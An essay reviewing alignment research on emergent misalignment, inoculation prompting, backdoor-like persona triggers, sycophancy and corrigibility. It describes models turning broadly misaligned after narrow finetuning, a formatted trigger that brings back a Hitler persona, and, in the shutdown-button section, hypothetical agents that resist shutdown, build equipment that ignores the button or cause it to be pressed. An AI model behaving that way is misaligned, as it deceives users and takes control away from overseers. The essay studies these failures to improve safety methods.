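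The largest such advantage was 16 to 17 points out of 100 with 24 test questions, but only about 1.5 to 4 points with 200 or more. Because this measure picks the most favourable pair, chance alone would produce some advantage, which would shrink with more questions. The search therefore found no convincing alternative. In general, the better a run fitted the bad advice, the worse its alignment elsewhere. This is consistent with Soligo and colleagues' result, since nothing in these schedules rewarded a narrow solution, but it suggests that an editor is unlikely to find such a solution by accident.

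Zhang and colleagues also examined why finetuning reduces alignment more on some questions than on others. The model's activations on a test question before finetuning predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in its alignment score afterwards. The more a test question's activations overlapped with those of the training questions, the more finetuning tended to shift both in the same direction. Overlap similarly predicts where edits to facts will spread.

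**Stopping early.** Schreiber and Goldstein had more success with insecure code. They saved copies of the models throughout training and looked for the last one that showed no statistically significant loss of alignment compared with models trained on secure code. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, before any such loss. On average, the last copy without a significant loss had learned 93% of the task. These copies may still have lost some alignment, because a small effect can fall short of statistical significance.

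Early stopping failed for medical advice. No model could keep 90% of its task performance without also losing alignment, because task performance and alignment changed together from early in training. Zhang and colleagues' financial advice is more like medical advice than code, which may be one reason their search failed.

**Changing which layers learn.** Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, compared the rate of unsafe answers in the training domain, *p*, with the rate in another domain, *q*. They varied the model, the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings, and for each pair of domains the results fell close to a single line:

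$$\Phi^{-1}(q) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope *β* measures how strongly the behaviour spreads. Common ways of restraining training, such as penalising large weights, reduced the spread mostly by reducing how much the model learned, without changing the slope much.

Restricting training to three consecutive layers did change the slope. When a model was trained on medical advice and tested on DIY advice, the slope was 0.63 if only the first three layers could learn and 0.37 if only the last three could. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions and 10% of DIY questions. If further training raised the medical rate to 84%, the DIY rate would rise to about 26% with a slope of 0.63 and 18% with a slope of 0.37. Training only the last three layers therefore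 reduces the spread of unsafe answers to DIY questions but doesn't eliminate it.

Some models did not fit the shared line. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted each model's results from those of the other models, the predictions fit well for sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery), with a median *R*² of 0.94, but less well for unsafe advice, with a median of 0.67.

### Harmless lessons that spread

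Training on harmless examples can also change a model's character. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues finetuned a model to use outdated names for bird species. In other conversations, the model then behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and cited the telegraph as a major recent invention. The change was large but involved neither malice nor damage to safety training.

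In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions and answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, such as a preference for Wagner's music, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Each of the 90 answers was innocuous by itself, so someone checking the examples one at a time for harmful content would have passed them all. The 90 answers shared a distinctive format. After training, the model still identified itself as ChatGPT in normal use, but when a question asked for that format, it often took on Hitler's identity and became broadly misaligned.

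The model's changes in the two experiments are easier to understand as inferences than as damage. A single period explains all the bird names, and a single person explains all the answers about topics such as music and family. In the terms used for edits to facts, the model changed whatever would make the training examples unsurprising, although the training only required it to reproduce those examples.

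### Inoculation prompting

If narrow training has broad effects because of what the trained behaviour implies, a developer might limit those effects by giving the model another explanation for the behaviour. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to each training example asking for the unwanted behaviour, then removes the instruction after training.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first showed this with a harmless case. They finetuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When they added an instruction to speak Spanish to each training example and kept the answers the same, the finetuned model answered in English but still often used capitals.

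They then trained models on insecure code, on cheating at tasks, and on unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. All three datasets caused some emergent misalignment. Telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced the misalignment in every case, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. For the models trained on insecure code, an instruction of similar form that didn't mention flawed code had no such effect, so the instruction's meaning matters.

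Inoculation helps more in some experiments than in others. Schreiber and Goldstein report that Tan and colleagues cut the rate from roughly 20% to 3% in GPT-4.1-mini. When Kaczér and colleagues tested inoculation on Qwen2.5-7B with medical advice, it only halved the rate, from 19.8% to 9.8%, though the narrow behaviour survived. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic achieved reductions of 75% to 90% in models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and that it has begun using the method to train Claude.

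Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction works by making the behaviour less surprising. A model that already speaks Spanish when told to needs little change to fit the examples, so training puts less pressure on it to change its general behaviour. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, who developed the technique at about the same time, report supporting evidence in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). In four of five cases, instructions that drew more of the unwanted behaviour from the original model also tended to inoculate better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90.

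The main drawback of inoculation is that the behaviour can still be triggered. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against the Hitler data by training it with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, then asked for its name in the special format. Without a system prompt, most of the inoculated models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler, whereas models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. But when the training instruction was restored, the rate was nearly 100%. Even an instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back in many answers.

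Inoculation also requires a developer to know in advance which behaviour to name, and its success can depend on one word. In Wichers and colleagues' test on sycophancy, replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made an instruction much less effective. Adding written reasoning to the training data reduces the problem of leftover triggers. In one test on DeepSeek-V3.1, a change in training that included such reasoning cut misaligned answers under the original instruction from 18.4% to 3.1%.

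Inoculation therefore ties a behaviour loosely to a context. It is useful when that context will rarely occur, but it protects less against a user searching for the trigger.

### Reasons instead of rules

Anthropic draws a practical lesson from results like these in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. The document, which Anthropic uses in training, describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. It replaces an earlier list of standalone principles and mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, though it keeps some firm rules for the highest-stakes situations.

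According to Anthropic's constitution, rules are predictable, and it is easier to check whether a model has followed them. But they can't anticipate every situation, and following one rigidly can defeat its purpose. Anthropic is also cautious about rules because it believes that even narrow training often affects a model's broader sense of what it is.

Its example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns to emotional topics. If Claude learned to follow this rule even when it was not in the person's interest, it might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself from blame than about helping the person. That attitude could then affect conversations that have nothing to do with emotions.

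The experiments support part of this reasoning, since they show that narrow training can have broad effects and that the circumstances around a behaviour influence those effects. They don't show that training on reasons produces better character than training on rules. A bad reason might have even broader effects than a bad rule, because it applies to more situations. To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of a model to behave identically in one domain, one from a bare rule and the other from an explanation, and compare their behaviour in other domains.

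In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after releasing it in ChatGPT. The company said that the model had become noticeably sycophantic, and that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Results from its standard tests and a trial with some users looked good. A few expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model anyway.

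The incident is weaker evidence than an experiment, because several things changed at once and there was no control. But it fits a later finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that models trained to flatter users who asked for legal advice became about as sycophantic on finance, security and sport, regardless of which layers were trained. A developer who rewards slightly too much agreement in one setting should expect too much agreement in others.

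### Why narrow lessons spread

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) contrasts two explanations of why narrow training changes a model's behaviour more broadly. The first is that the model uses the training examples as evidence about who wrote them, and updates its representation of the author whose text it is producing. The second is that the broader change is a by-product of optimisation, because the directions in which training moves the weights happen to affect other behaviour too. A third idea, that models contain a reusable representation of a bad character, could be part of either explanation.

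**A shared persona.** *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found a feature in an OpenAI model that responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Activating it artificially made the original model misaligned. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models, and steering with them produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories of villains and domination.

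Steering with a feature can cause misalignment, but that doesn't show that finetuning works through the same feature. Wang and Veitch's edits for truthfulness often succeeded at random places in a model, and Mukherjee and colleagues found that steering had the greatest effect at different layers from those where training spread furthest. Nadaf's experiment addresses this more directly. Before any finetuning, Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B on identical answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once as careful. The differences in activations between the two runs were similar across four unrelated domains.

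Removing these directions from the activations throughout finetuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. This is strong evidence that the directions contribute to misalignment in this model. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the experiment doesn't show that the persona is responsible only for the spread of misalignment beyond that advice.

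A persona may be easier to separate from a task that doesn't consist of bad behaviour. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) studied models that pick up a trait from data in which the trait isn't visible. A penalty aimed at the trait's direction reduced misaligned answers from 29.6% to 6.5% with no loss of accuracy on the task. A general KL penalty strong enough to reduce them to 3.6% lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points.

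Soligo and colleagues' results explain why training would produce the general solution when a narrow one is also available, but not why such a small change can make a model reckless about everything. A persona would explain the small change, because if the model has already learned to represent reckless speakers from its training text, finetuning only has to strengthen that representation. The representation corresponds to the number that all questions share in the two-number example.

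**Inference about the author** best explains the teaching control. Suppose a malicious programmer would slip a flaw into 90% of programs and an honest one would make such a mistake in 10%. Someone who starts 1% confident that the author is malicious should be about 8% confident after one flawed program and 88% after three. If users had asked for the flaws, both programmers would supply them equally often, and the confidence should stay at 1%. The bird names fit the same pattern, except that the inference is about the author's century rather than the author's motives.

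Nadaf also found that spreading a fixed number of bad examples over four domains caused more misalignment than combining models trained on each domain separately. This is the expected result if a model infers its character from its training data, because bad advice in four domains is stronger evidence of a bad adviser than bad advice in one.

Other evidence shows that models don't always respond to training as a rational reader would. After training on insecure code, Nadaf's own model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time. After training on the teaching version, it gave them slightly more often, at 4.5% to 8.0%. Slocum and colleagues found that models adopted most of the implanted false beliefs even when a notice labelled the training documents as false.

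The three explanations are compatible, and the most likely account combines them. Models learn from human writing that certain behaviours go together in certain kinds of people. This gives them shared representations of character, which make the general solution easy to learn. Training then uses these representations whenever they fit the examples well, so the result resembles an inference about whoever wrote the examples, even if the model does no reasoning. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, from November 2026, still describes the cause as contested.

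If this account is right, emergent misalignment is an odd side effect. Someone who discovered that a colleague had been hiding flaws in customers' software would have good reason to distrust that colleague's advice on other subjects, but the discovery would give the colleague's replacement no reason to behave badly. A language model learns about authors by learning to write like them, so finetuning turns a sensible conclusion about an author into a change in the model's own behavior.

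## Whether a single goal can be corrected on its own

A developer may want to change one of a model's goals because the original instructions were wrong, the model learned something unintended, or the developer changed their mind. Emergent misalignment and the links between values show that such a change often spreads beyond that goal. Better methods might limit the spread, but some arguments imply that no method could correct one goal alone, because every goal depends on beliefs and other goals. Another argument is that a network may contain nothing an editor could single out as the goal.

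Suppose an assistant praises a user's weak business plan. Its developer thinks the assistant cares too much about approval, and the developer wants to reduce only that concern.

### Desires and beliefs as a pattern

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we can attribute a desire to someone only together with many beliefs and other desires. A person who opens an umbrella probably wants to stay dry if they believe that it is raining and that umbrellas keep the rain off. With other beliefs, they might be testing the umbrella or signalling to a friend. No single action reveals a desire, so an observer has to look for a whole set of beliefs and desires that makes sense of the person's behaviour. The assistant's praise is ambiguous in the same way, because the assistant may want approval and believe that praise will win it, or want to help and believe that the plan is good.

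If Davidson is right, an editor can't give a model a desire that has no connection to its beliefs. But his argument is about what must be present for a desire to exist, so it doesn't show that changing one desire must change the others. A plank has a length in metres only by comparison with other objects, yet a carpenter can saw ten centimetres off it without changing the length of anything else. Similarly, the assistant may need many beliefs about people and praise to want approval at all, but an editor could weaken that desire without changing those beliefs.

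If beliefs and desires explain behaviour only in combination, someone editing a model may not be able to tell from a change in its behaviour whether the edit changed a belief or a desire.

### The same preferences from different beliefs and desires

Richard Jeffrey's decision theory makes this problem precise. As Joyce (2000) presents it in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, an agent prefers one proposition to another if it would rather learn that the first is true. The value *U* of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities *P*. For two propositions that can't both be true,

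$$U(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)\,U(A) + P(B)\,U(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}$$

Suppose the business plan can make a profit, break even or lose money. An even-handed agent thinks these outcomes are equally likely and values them at 1, 0 and −1. An optimistic agent gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and values them at 2/3, 0 and −2. The optimist thinks a loss is a third as likely as a profit, but three times as bad as a profit is good.

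| What the agent might learn | Value for the even-handed agent | Value for the optimistic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | 1 | 2/3 |
| Profit or breaking even | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| Breaking even | 0 | 0 |
| Profit or loss | 0 | 0 |
| Breaking even or loss | −1/2 | −2/3 |
| Loss | −1 | −2 |

Both agents rank every option in the same order, so nobody could tell them apart from these preferences.

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the general rule. If we set the scale so that the average value of all the possibilities is 0, the same preferences also fit

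$$P'(X) = P(X)\,(1 + c\,U(X)), \qquad U'(X) = \frac{a\,U(X)}{1 + c\,U(X)}$$

Here *a* is any positive number, and *c* is any number that keeps 1 + *cU*(*X*) above zero for every proposition. Setting *a* to 1 and *c* to 1/2 produces the optimist. This raises the probability of a profit from 1/3 to 1/3 × 3/2 = 1/2 and lowers the value of a profit from 1 to 1 ÷ 3/2 = 2/3. The ranking stays the same because the new value of a proposition always rises with its old value. In this example *c* can be anything between −1 and 1. Keeping *a* at 1 and setting *c* to −1/2 produces a pessimist, who gives the outcomes probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 and values them at 2, 0 and −2/3.

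Having only three outcomes makes it easier for different agents to rank the options alike, but the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that the ambiguity remains even if the agent ranks infinitely many propositions, each of which divides into more specific ones. It disappears only when the values have no upper or lower limit.

The effects of an edit can be just as ambiguous. Before an edit, the even-handed agent is indifferent between learning that the plan will break even and learning that it will end in either a profit or a loss. Suppose that after the edit it would rather learn that the plan will break even. The edit may have changed a value, so that a loss now counts as −3 while the three outcomes remain equally likely. Or it may have changed the agent's beliefs, so that the probabilities of profit, breaking even and loss are now 2/11, 3/11 and 6/11, while their values remain 1, 0 and −1.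 Both changes produce the same ranking of all the options in the table. A developer who wanted the assistant to care more about users' losses might therefore only have made it more pessimistic.

Evidence about beliefs could separate a change in beliefs from a change in goals. Elliott, in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, divides ways of measuring belief into those based on relations between beliefs and those based on choices. Joyce favours adding information about beliefs. In the example, it is enough to ask whether the agent thinks a loss is more likely than a profit. If it does, its beliefs have changed. More generally, *Notes to Decision Theory* (Steele and Stefánsson 2020) points out that two probability functions must be identical if they rank all of an infinite set of propositions in the same order. Joyce argues that such beliefs are real even if they never show up in preferences.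 A Buddhist who had extinguished all desire, for example, could still think some events unlikely.

Bets can also help show what an agent believes. If an agent would rather win a prize when the plan makes a loss than win the same prize when it makes a profit, it seems to think a loss is more likely. But the prize might be worth more to the agent after a loss. Theories that derive a single set of probabilities from bets assume that a prize is worth the same whatever happens.

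For language models, a better test would separate forecasting from choosing. A researcher could ask the edited assistant to forecast the plan's results as accurately as possible, then, in a separate task, give it the probabilities and ask what the user should do. The edit would have changed a value if the advice became more cautious while the forecasts stayed the same, and a belief if only the forecasts changed. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that this could work for strong models, because the probabilities those models state predict their decisions well.

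### Goals that serve other goals

An assistant that seeks approval may value it for its own sake, or may seek it because users who like the assistant give it more chances to help. In the second case, an edit that removed only the interest in approval would leave the wish to help and the belief that approval makes helping easier, so a model that works out how to achieve its goals would start seeking approval again. If the developer changed the wish to help instead, the assistant might stop seeking approval without any edit to its interest in approval.

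*How model editing could help with the alignment problem*, a 2023 essay, gives the example of a chatbot that must not help people find poisonous mushrooms. The developer replaces every fact the chatbot knows about where the mushrooms grow. If the chatbot's goal is to harm its users, this edit removes one way to do so but doesn't change the goal. The chatbot could still persuade users that foraging requires no precautions, or relearn the facts from a document that a user supplies.

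In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues raise the same objection to penalties for bad behaviour. Suppose an agent has the wrong goal and believes that its programmers will change the goal if they notice. A penalty for deception gives the agent a reason to look for ways to mislead them that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare using such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element that competes with the heating coil, instead of redesigning the coil.

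A developer can avoid the problem by changing a goal at its source. If the assistant seeks approval in order to help, the developer could change its belief that approval makes helping easier, or arrange things so that the belief is false. The assistant's interest in approval would then fade for good reason. If the assistant values approval for its own sake, the developer can edit that goal directly, and no further goal would bring it back. So the argument rules out removing a means while keeping everything that makes it attractive, but not correcting an end.

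The argument also assumes that an agent keeps working out anew how to achieve its goals. A trained network may instead have learned to pursue something useful out of habit, and continue after it stops being useful. Editing the goal that the habit once served might then leave the habit in place, whereas removing the habit directly might have a lasting effect.

Editors therefore need to know which goals are ends, and people's choices often don't show this. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she prefers the taste, an AI assistant should cook vegetables more often, but if she dislikes them and chose them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

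They also show that slightly confusing means with ends can have terrible results. In their example, an agent spends most of its time in an ordinary state worth 0 points. At each step there, it has a 1% chance of moving to a state that serves as a means. The agent loses 1 point in that state, but it can go straight on to the end, which is worth 20 points, and then return to the ordinary state. A full cycle takes an average of 102 steps and earns 19 points, or about 0.19 points per step.

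Now suppose the agent learns its goals from a person's choices and mistakenly gives the means a value of 1 instead of −1. By its own measure, it scores 1 point per step if it stays at the means, compared with about 0.21 for completing the cycle, so it stays there and never reaches the end. By the person's measure, it loses 1 point at every step, which is the worst possible result.

A common method of learning people's goals from their choices can mistake means for ends. It assumes that people choose between short sequences of events by adding up the rewards in each, but people also consider what is likely to happen next. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do this when comparing single steps, the method can learn how useful each state is for the future instead of how good it is in itself. An editor who relies on such choices could turn a means into an end while trying to adjust it.

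### Considerations whose worth depends on others

Even a goal pursued for its own sake may not have a fixed value. In 1903, the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts, and called such wholes organic unities. A beautiful object that nobody sees may have little value, and so may consciousness by itself, but consciousness of the beautiful object can have far more value than the two added together.

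Moore thought that each part kept its own value in every whole. Jonathan Dancy, a more recent philosopher, denies this. His view, particularism, holds that the same consideration can count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another. Having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to them, but it may be no reason at all if you discover that your friend stole it from a library. This is holism about reasons and value, and it doesn't depend on holism about the meaning of beliefs.

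Suppose an assistant should give praise a weight of 1 in its decisions when a plan is good and −2 when it is weak, but it gives praise a weight of 1 in both cases. A developer who subtracts 3 from this weight will stop the flattery, but the assistant will then also withhold praise from good plans. The developer needs to change how the weight depends on the quality of the plan. Steering is badly suited to this because it adds the same vector to the activations for both good and weak plans.

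However, a developer who knows what a consideration's weight depends on can change it in some cases and leave the rest alone, for example by lowering the weight of praise only for weak plans. Many opponents of particularism would add that the weight stops varying once we describe the consideration fully. Even if praise sometimes counts against a response, accurate praise might always count in its favour. On this view, the goal to correct is a larger one that includes the relevant conditions.

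Dancy would reply that no finite list of conditions covers every case. If he is right, the developer can't write down exactly what the assistant should care about. They would have to teach it with examples and rely on its judgement in new cases, as parents do with children. That would make a correction harder to specify and check, but it wouldn't show that correcting one concern must disturb unrelated ones.

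### Making an agent indifferent to being switched off

An agent that tries to maximise some measure of value, *U*, will usually achieve more *U* if it keeps maximising it. Soares and colleagues point out that the agent therefore has a reason to resist any change to that goal, even if it knows that its programmers intended a different one. They ask whether a developer could correct this resistance without changing the agent's other goals.

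"Corrigibility" examines the simplest kind of correction, a button that switches the agent off. The agent and any other agents it builds should shut down when somebody presses the button. The agent should neither prevent the press nor cause it. Until the button is pressed, the agent should pursue its normal goal.

The obvious approach is to reward the agent for shutting down, but the right reward is hard to choose. If the reward is too small, the agent will try to stop people from pressing the shutdown button, and if it is too large, the agent will try to get them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) asked how to make an AI indifferent to explosives that a person stands ready to detonate to destroy it. The solution is to add a term to the agent's utility function so that it expects the same value whether or not it is shut down.

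In Soares and colleagues' version, the agent chooses an action *a*, observes whether somebody presses the button, and then acts again. If *Uₙ* measures success at the normal goal and *Uₛ* measures how well the agent shuts down, its overall goal is

$$U = \begin{cases} U_n & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_s + f(a) & \text{if somebody presses it} \end{cases}$$

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_n \mid \text{not pressed};\, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_s \mid \text{pressed};\, a]$$

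The symbol 𝔼 stands for an expected value. Suppose the agent expects 10 points from carrying on and 2 from shutting down. The extra term *f* is then 8, so the agent expects 10 points whether or not somebody presses the button, and it would not give up any points to affect whether that happens. Once somebody presses it, the agent can no longer change *f*, so it gets the most points by shutting down properly.

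The agent does obey the button, but the extra term causes two problems.

Suppose the agent is writing software for construction equipment. Making the equipment obey the shutdown button takes extra work, which lowers the agent's expected score at its normal goal from 10 to 9.9. If the agent skips this work and somebody presses the button, the equipment will keep running and the agent's shutdown score will be −98 instead of 2. The term *f* fully compensates for this loss. With the dangerous equipment, *f* is 108, so the agent expects 10 points whether or not the button is pressed. With the safe equipment, it expects 9.9. The agent therefore builds the dangerous equipment, and would do so however bad the consequences of a failed shutdown were.

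Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5 points. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the expected score given that the button isn't pressed is 10. Since *f* gives the agent that same score when the button is pressed, it builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach the button might plan to do something destructive after every disappointment, so that people would press the button.

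Soares and colleagues suggest that the second problem might go away if the agent reasoned about what its actions cause, not just what they are evidence for. The first is harder to fix because the method is designed to compensate the agent fully. They note that another version of Armstrong's method avoids the first problem, but its agents still act as if they had false beliefs and can take bad gambles. None of the proposals in *Corrigibility* meets all of the requirements.

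The failures come from trying to change an attitude without changing what follows from it. Someone who accepted that others might need to switch them off would try to keep the switch working. The added term makes the agent indifferent to whether anyone presses the button, but gives it no reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues also prove that until the agent sees whether anyone has pressed the button, it acts exactly like an agent that has the original goal and believes nobody will press it. As in Jeffrey's theory, a change in the agent's values produces the same choices as a change in its beliefs.

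These results are about ideal agents that maximise a fixed measure of value. Current language models may not work like that, so they may not fail in the same ways. But anyone who trains a model to accept shutdown still has to decide how much effort the model should put into keeping shutdown possible, and they can't work that out from the instruction to change nothing else.

### Replacing the goal of a planner

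Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes replacing a system's goal instead of adding a term to it. The idea, known as "retargeting the search", assumes that an advanced AI contains a general planner, a process that takes in a goal and searches for ways to achieve it. An editor with good enough tools for reading the network would then do three things:

1. Find the AI's internal concept of what people want it to pursue, such as the user's intention.
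2. Find the planner.
3. Set the planner's goal to that concept.

The plan assumes that the AI has a concept close enough to the intended goal and that its planner can work for many goals. If both are true, the AI would keep its knowledge and skills and use them for the new goal. Wentworth accepts that the editor still has to choose the right goal and might have to repeat the edit throughout training. He would not trust the method with a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous.

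The main dispute in the comments on Wentworth's post is about the second assumption. Searching every possible plan takes far too long, so efficient planners use shortcuts, and many shortcuts work for only one goal. The chess program Stockfish combines search with rules for judging which positions are likely to win. If someone changed its goal to keeping as many pawns as possible, most of those rules would be useless, and so would its tables of solved endgames. Replacing the goal but not the shortcuts would therefore produce a poor planner.

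Wentworth replies that many shortcuts depend on the setting rather than the goal. In a maze, the straight-line distance to a destination is a useful guide wherever the destination is. People also use the same general abilities to find housing, organise events and send books abroad. A planner may set itself smaller goals along the way, but the editor would need to replace only the top-level goal.

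One commenter asked whether the method would work on an adult human if we could read and edit the brain. Wentworth thought it basically would, but the result would be "something quite different from a human", because most people don't pursue a single goal all the time. So even if retargeting works, it is not really a local correction. The developer of the approval-seeking assistant wants the same assistant with one concern reduced, but retargeting would give it a new purpose that governs everything it does.

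### Looking for a goal inside a network

Retargeting a network would be impossible if no separate component held its goal. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for such a component in a network with 3.5 million weights that had learned to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

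Mini and colleagues used three distances between the cheese, the corner and the point where the two routes divided to predict which route the network would take. They were right 82.4% of the time, while always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. The network therefore seemed to have at least two goals, and the layout of the maze influenced which one it pursued.

About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 grids called channels, and 11 of these tracked the position of the cheese. To check what these 11 channels did, the researchers replaced the activations in them with ones from another maze. The network's preferred move at the dividing point changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

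They then redirected the network by setting one of that layer's 32,768 activations to a large positive value. The network often headed for the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, but it couldn't be sent everywhere. On a measure of how readily it took the direct path to a chosen square, editing one channel scored 0.647 and editing all 11 scored 0.695. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so other parts of the network must also have tracked the cheese.

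The researchers also computed the difference in activations between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting this difference made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the corner changed the network's behavior only when they added it. Using both interventions produced both effects, so the two goals were separable to some extent.

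Mini and colleagues describe the goals in this network as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". But the edited channels represent the cheese's location, so changing them may have given the network a false belief about where the cheese was and left its goal of reaching cheese unchanged. Subtracting the cheese vector likewise often had the same effect as stopping the network from seeing the cheese. Because the network only moves, Jeffrey's ambiguity is especially hard to resolve here. A network that also reported where the cheese was would allow a better test. If an edit sent it elsewhere while its reports stayed accurate, the edit would have changed a goal.

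A newer experiment is less open to this objection because it changed the agent's weights instead of what the agent seemed to perceive. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) used a transformer with about 5 million weights that had learned to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Players have to survive, fight monsters, gather materials and make tools, so the same skills can serve many goals.

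The first attempt was to find the agent's current goal in its activations. Simple classifiers could predict from the activations what the agent would collect or make next, but they did just as well from the view of the game alone. Adding the classifiers' learned directions to the activations also didn't make the agent pursue other goals. So this method found no sign of a place where the agent stored its current goal.

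The second attempt had more success. The researcher finetuned copies of the agent on new rewards, such as points only for killing cows or making torches, while penalising changes to the weights. The researcher then copied only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to match the finetuned copy at the new task. When the researcher copied in the weights for two tasks at once, the agent usually pursued both.

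The important weights for hunting zombies and hunting skeletons overlapped a lot, as expected for tasks that need similar skills. But each set of weights was tied to a particular task, and no single set could be edited to give the agent whatever goal the editor chose. The post suggests that the edits may only have strengthened reflexes, such as mining coal whenever coal is nearby. The scores measured how well the agent did at the added tasks, not whether its other behaviour changed only where it should.

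The lack of a slot is a serious problem for Wentworth's proposal, at least in agents like these. It is less of a problem for correcting a goal in general, because a goal can be a distinct cause of behaviour without having its own component, just as beliefs can be separate even if their storage is scattered. The agent took on a new task after a change to at most 1% of its weights. Both networks are also tiny compared with a language model, which is trained on text about a wide range of goals and may represent them more generally.

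### What it could mean to correct one goal

Correcting a goal could mean changing its content and nothing else, not even the assistant's choices. This is incoherent under the behavioural definition of a goal, because an assistant that still did everything that wins approval would still have the goal of winning approval. An atomist could insist that the goal's content had changed even though the assistant's choices had not, but such an edit would be useless to a developer.

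Correcting a single goal could also mean changing one behaviour. A developer could stop the assistant from praising weak business plans, and for some purposes that would be enough. But if the assistant still wanted approval, it might flatter users about their essays or hide bad news from them. A narrow change can also be hard to maintain, as Soligo and colleagues found with bad medical advice.

These arguments don't rule out correcting a single goal, if that means changing the goal together with the changes it warrants. Davidson's argument allows this because a desire can change while the beliefs around it stay the same. The argument from means and ends shows only that the editor has to change the underlying goal rather than the goals that serve it, and the argument from particularism shows only that some goals need conditions. A goal spread across a network is harder to find, but it may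 still be possible to change. Correcting the assistant's interest in approval in this way would change its answers about essays as well as business plans, but not its forecasts or its willingness to praise good work.

This sense is coherent only to the extent that the question of which changes are warranted has an answer. If the assistant cares less about approval, it should flatter people less, but it isn't obvious whether it should also be less polite. When there are good reasons on both sides, the developer has to decide what the corrected goal includes, and two developers could reasonably decide differently.

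To test whether such an edit worked, a researcher could train two copies of a model to seek approval, the first for its own sake and the second because approval gives it more chances to help. The researcher would then use the same edit to reduce both copies' interest in approval, and place them in new situations where approval is unusually useful for helping. If the edit removed only the approval goal, the first copy should seek approval only as far as it helps. The second should start seeking approval again, because the edit would not have removed its reason for doing so.
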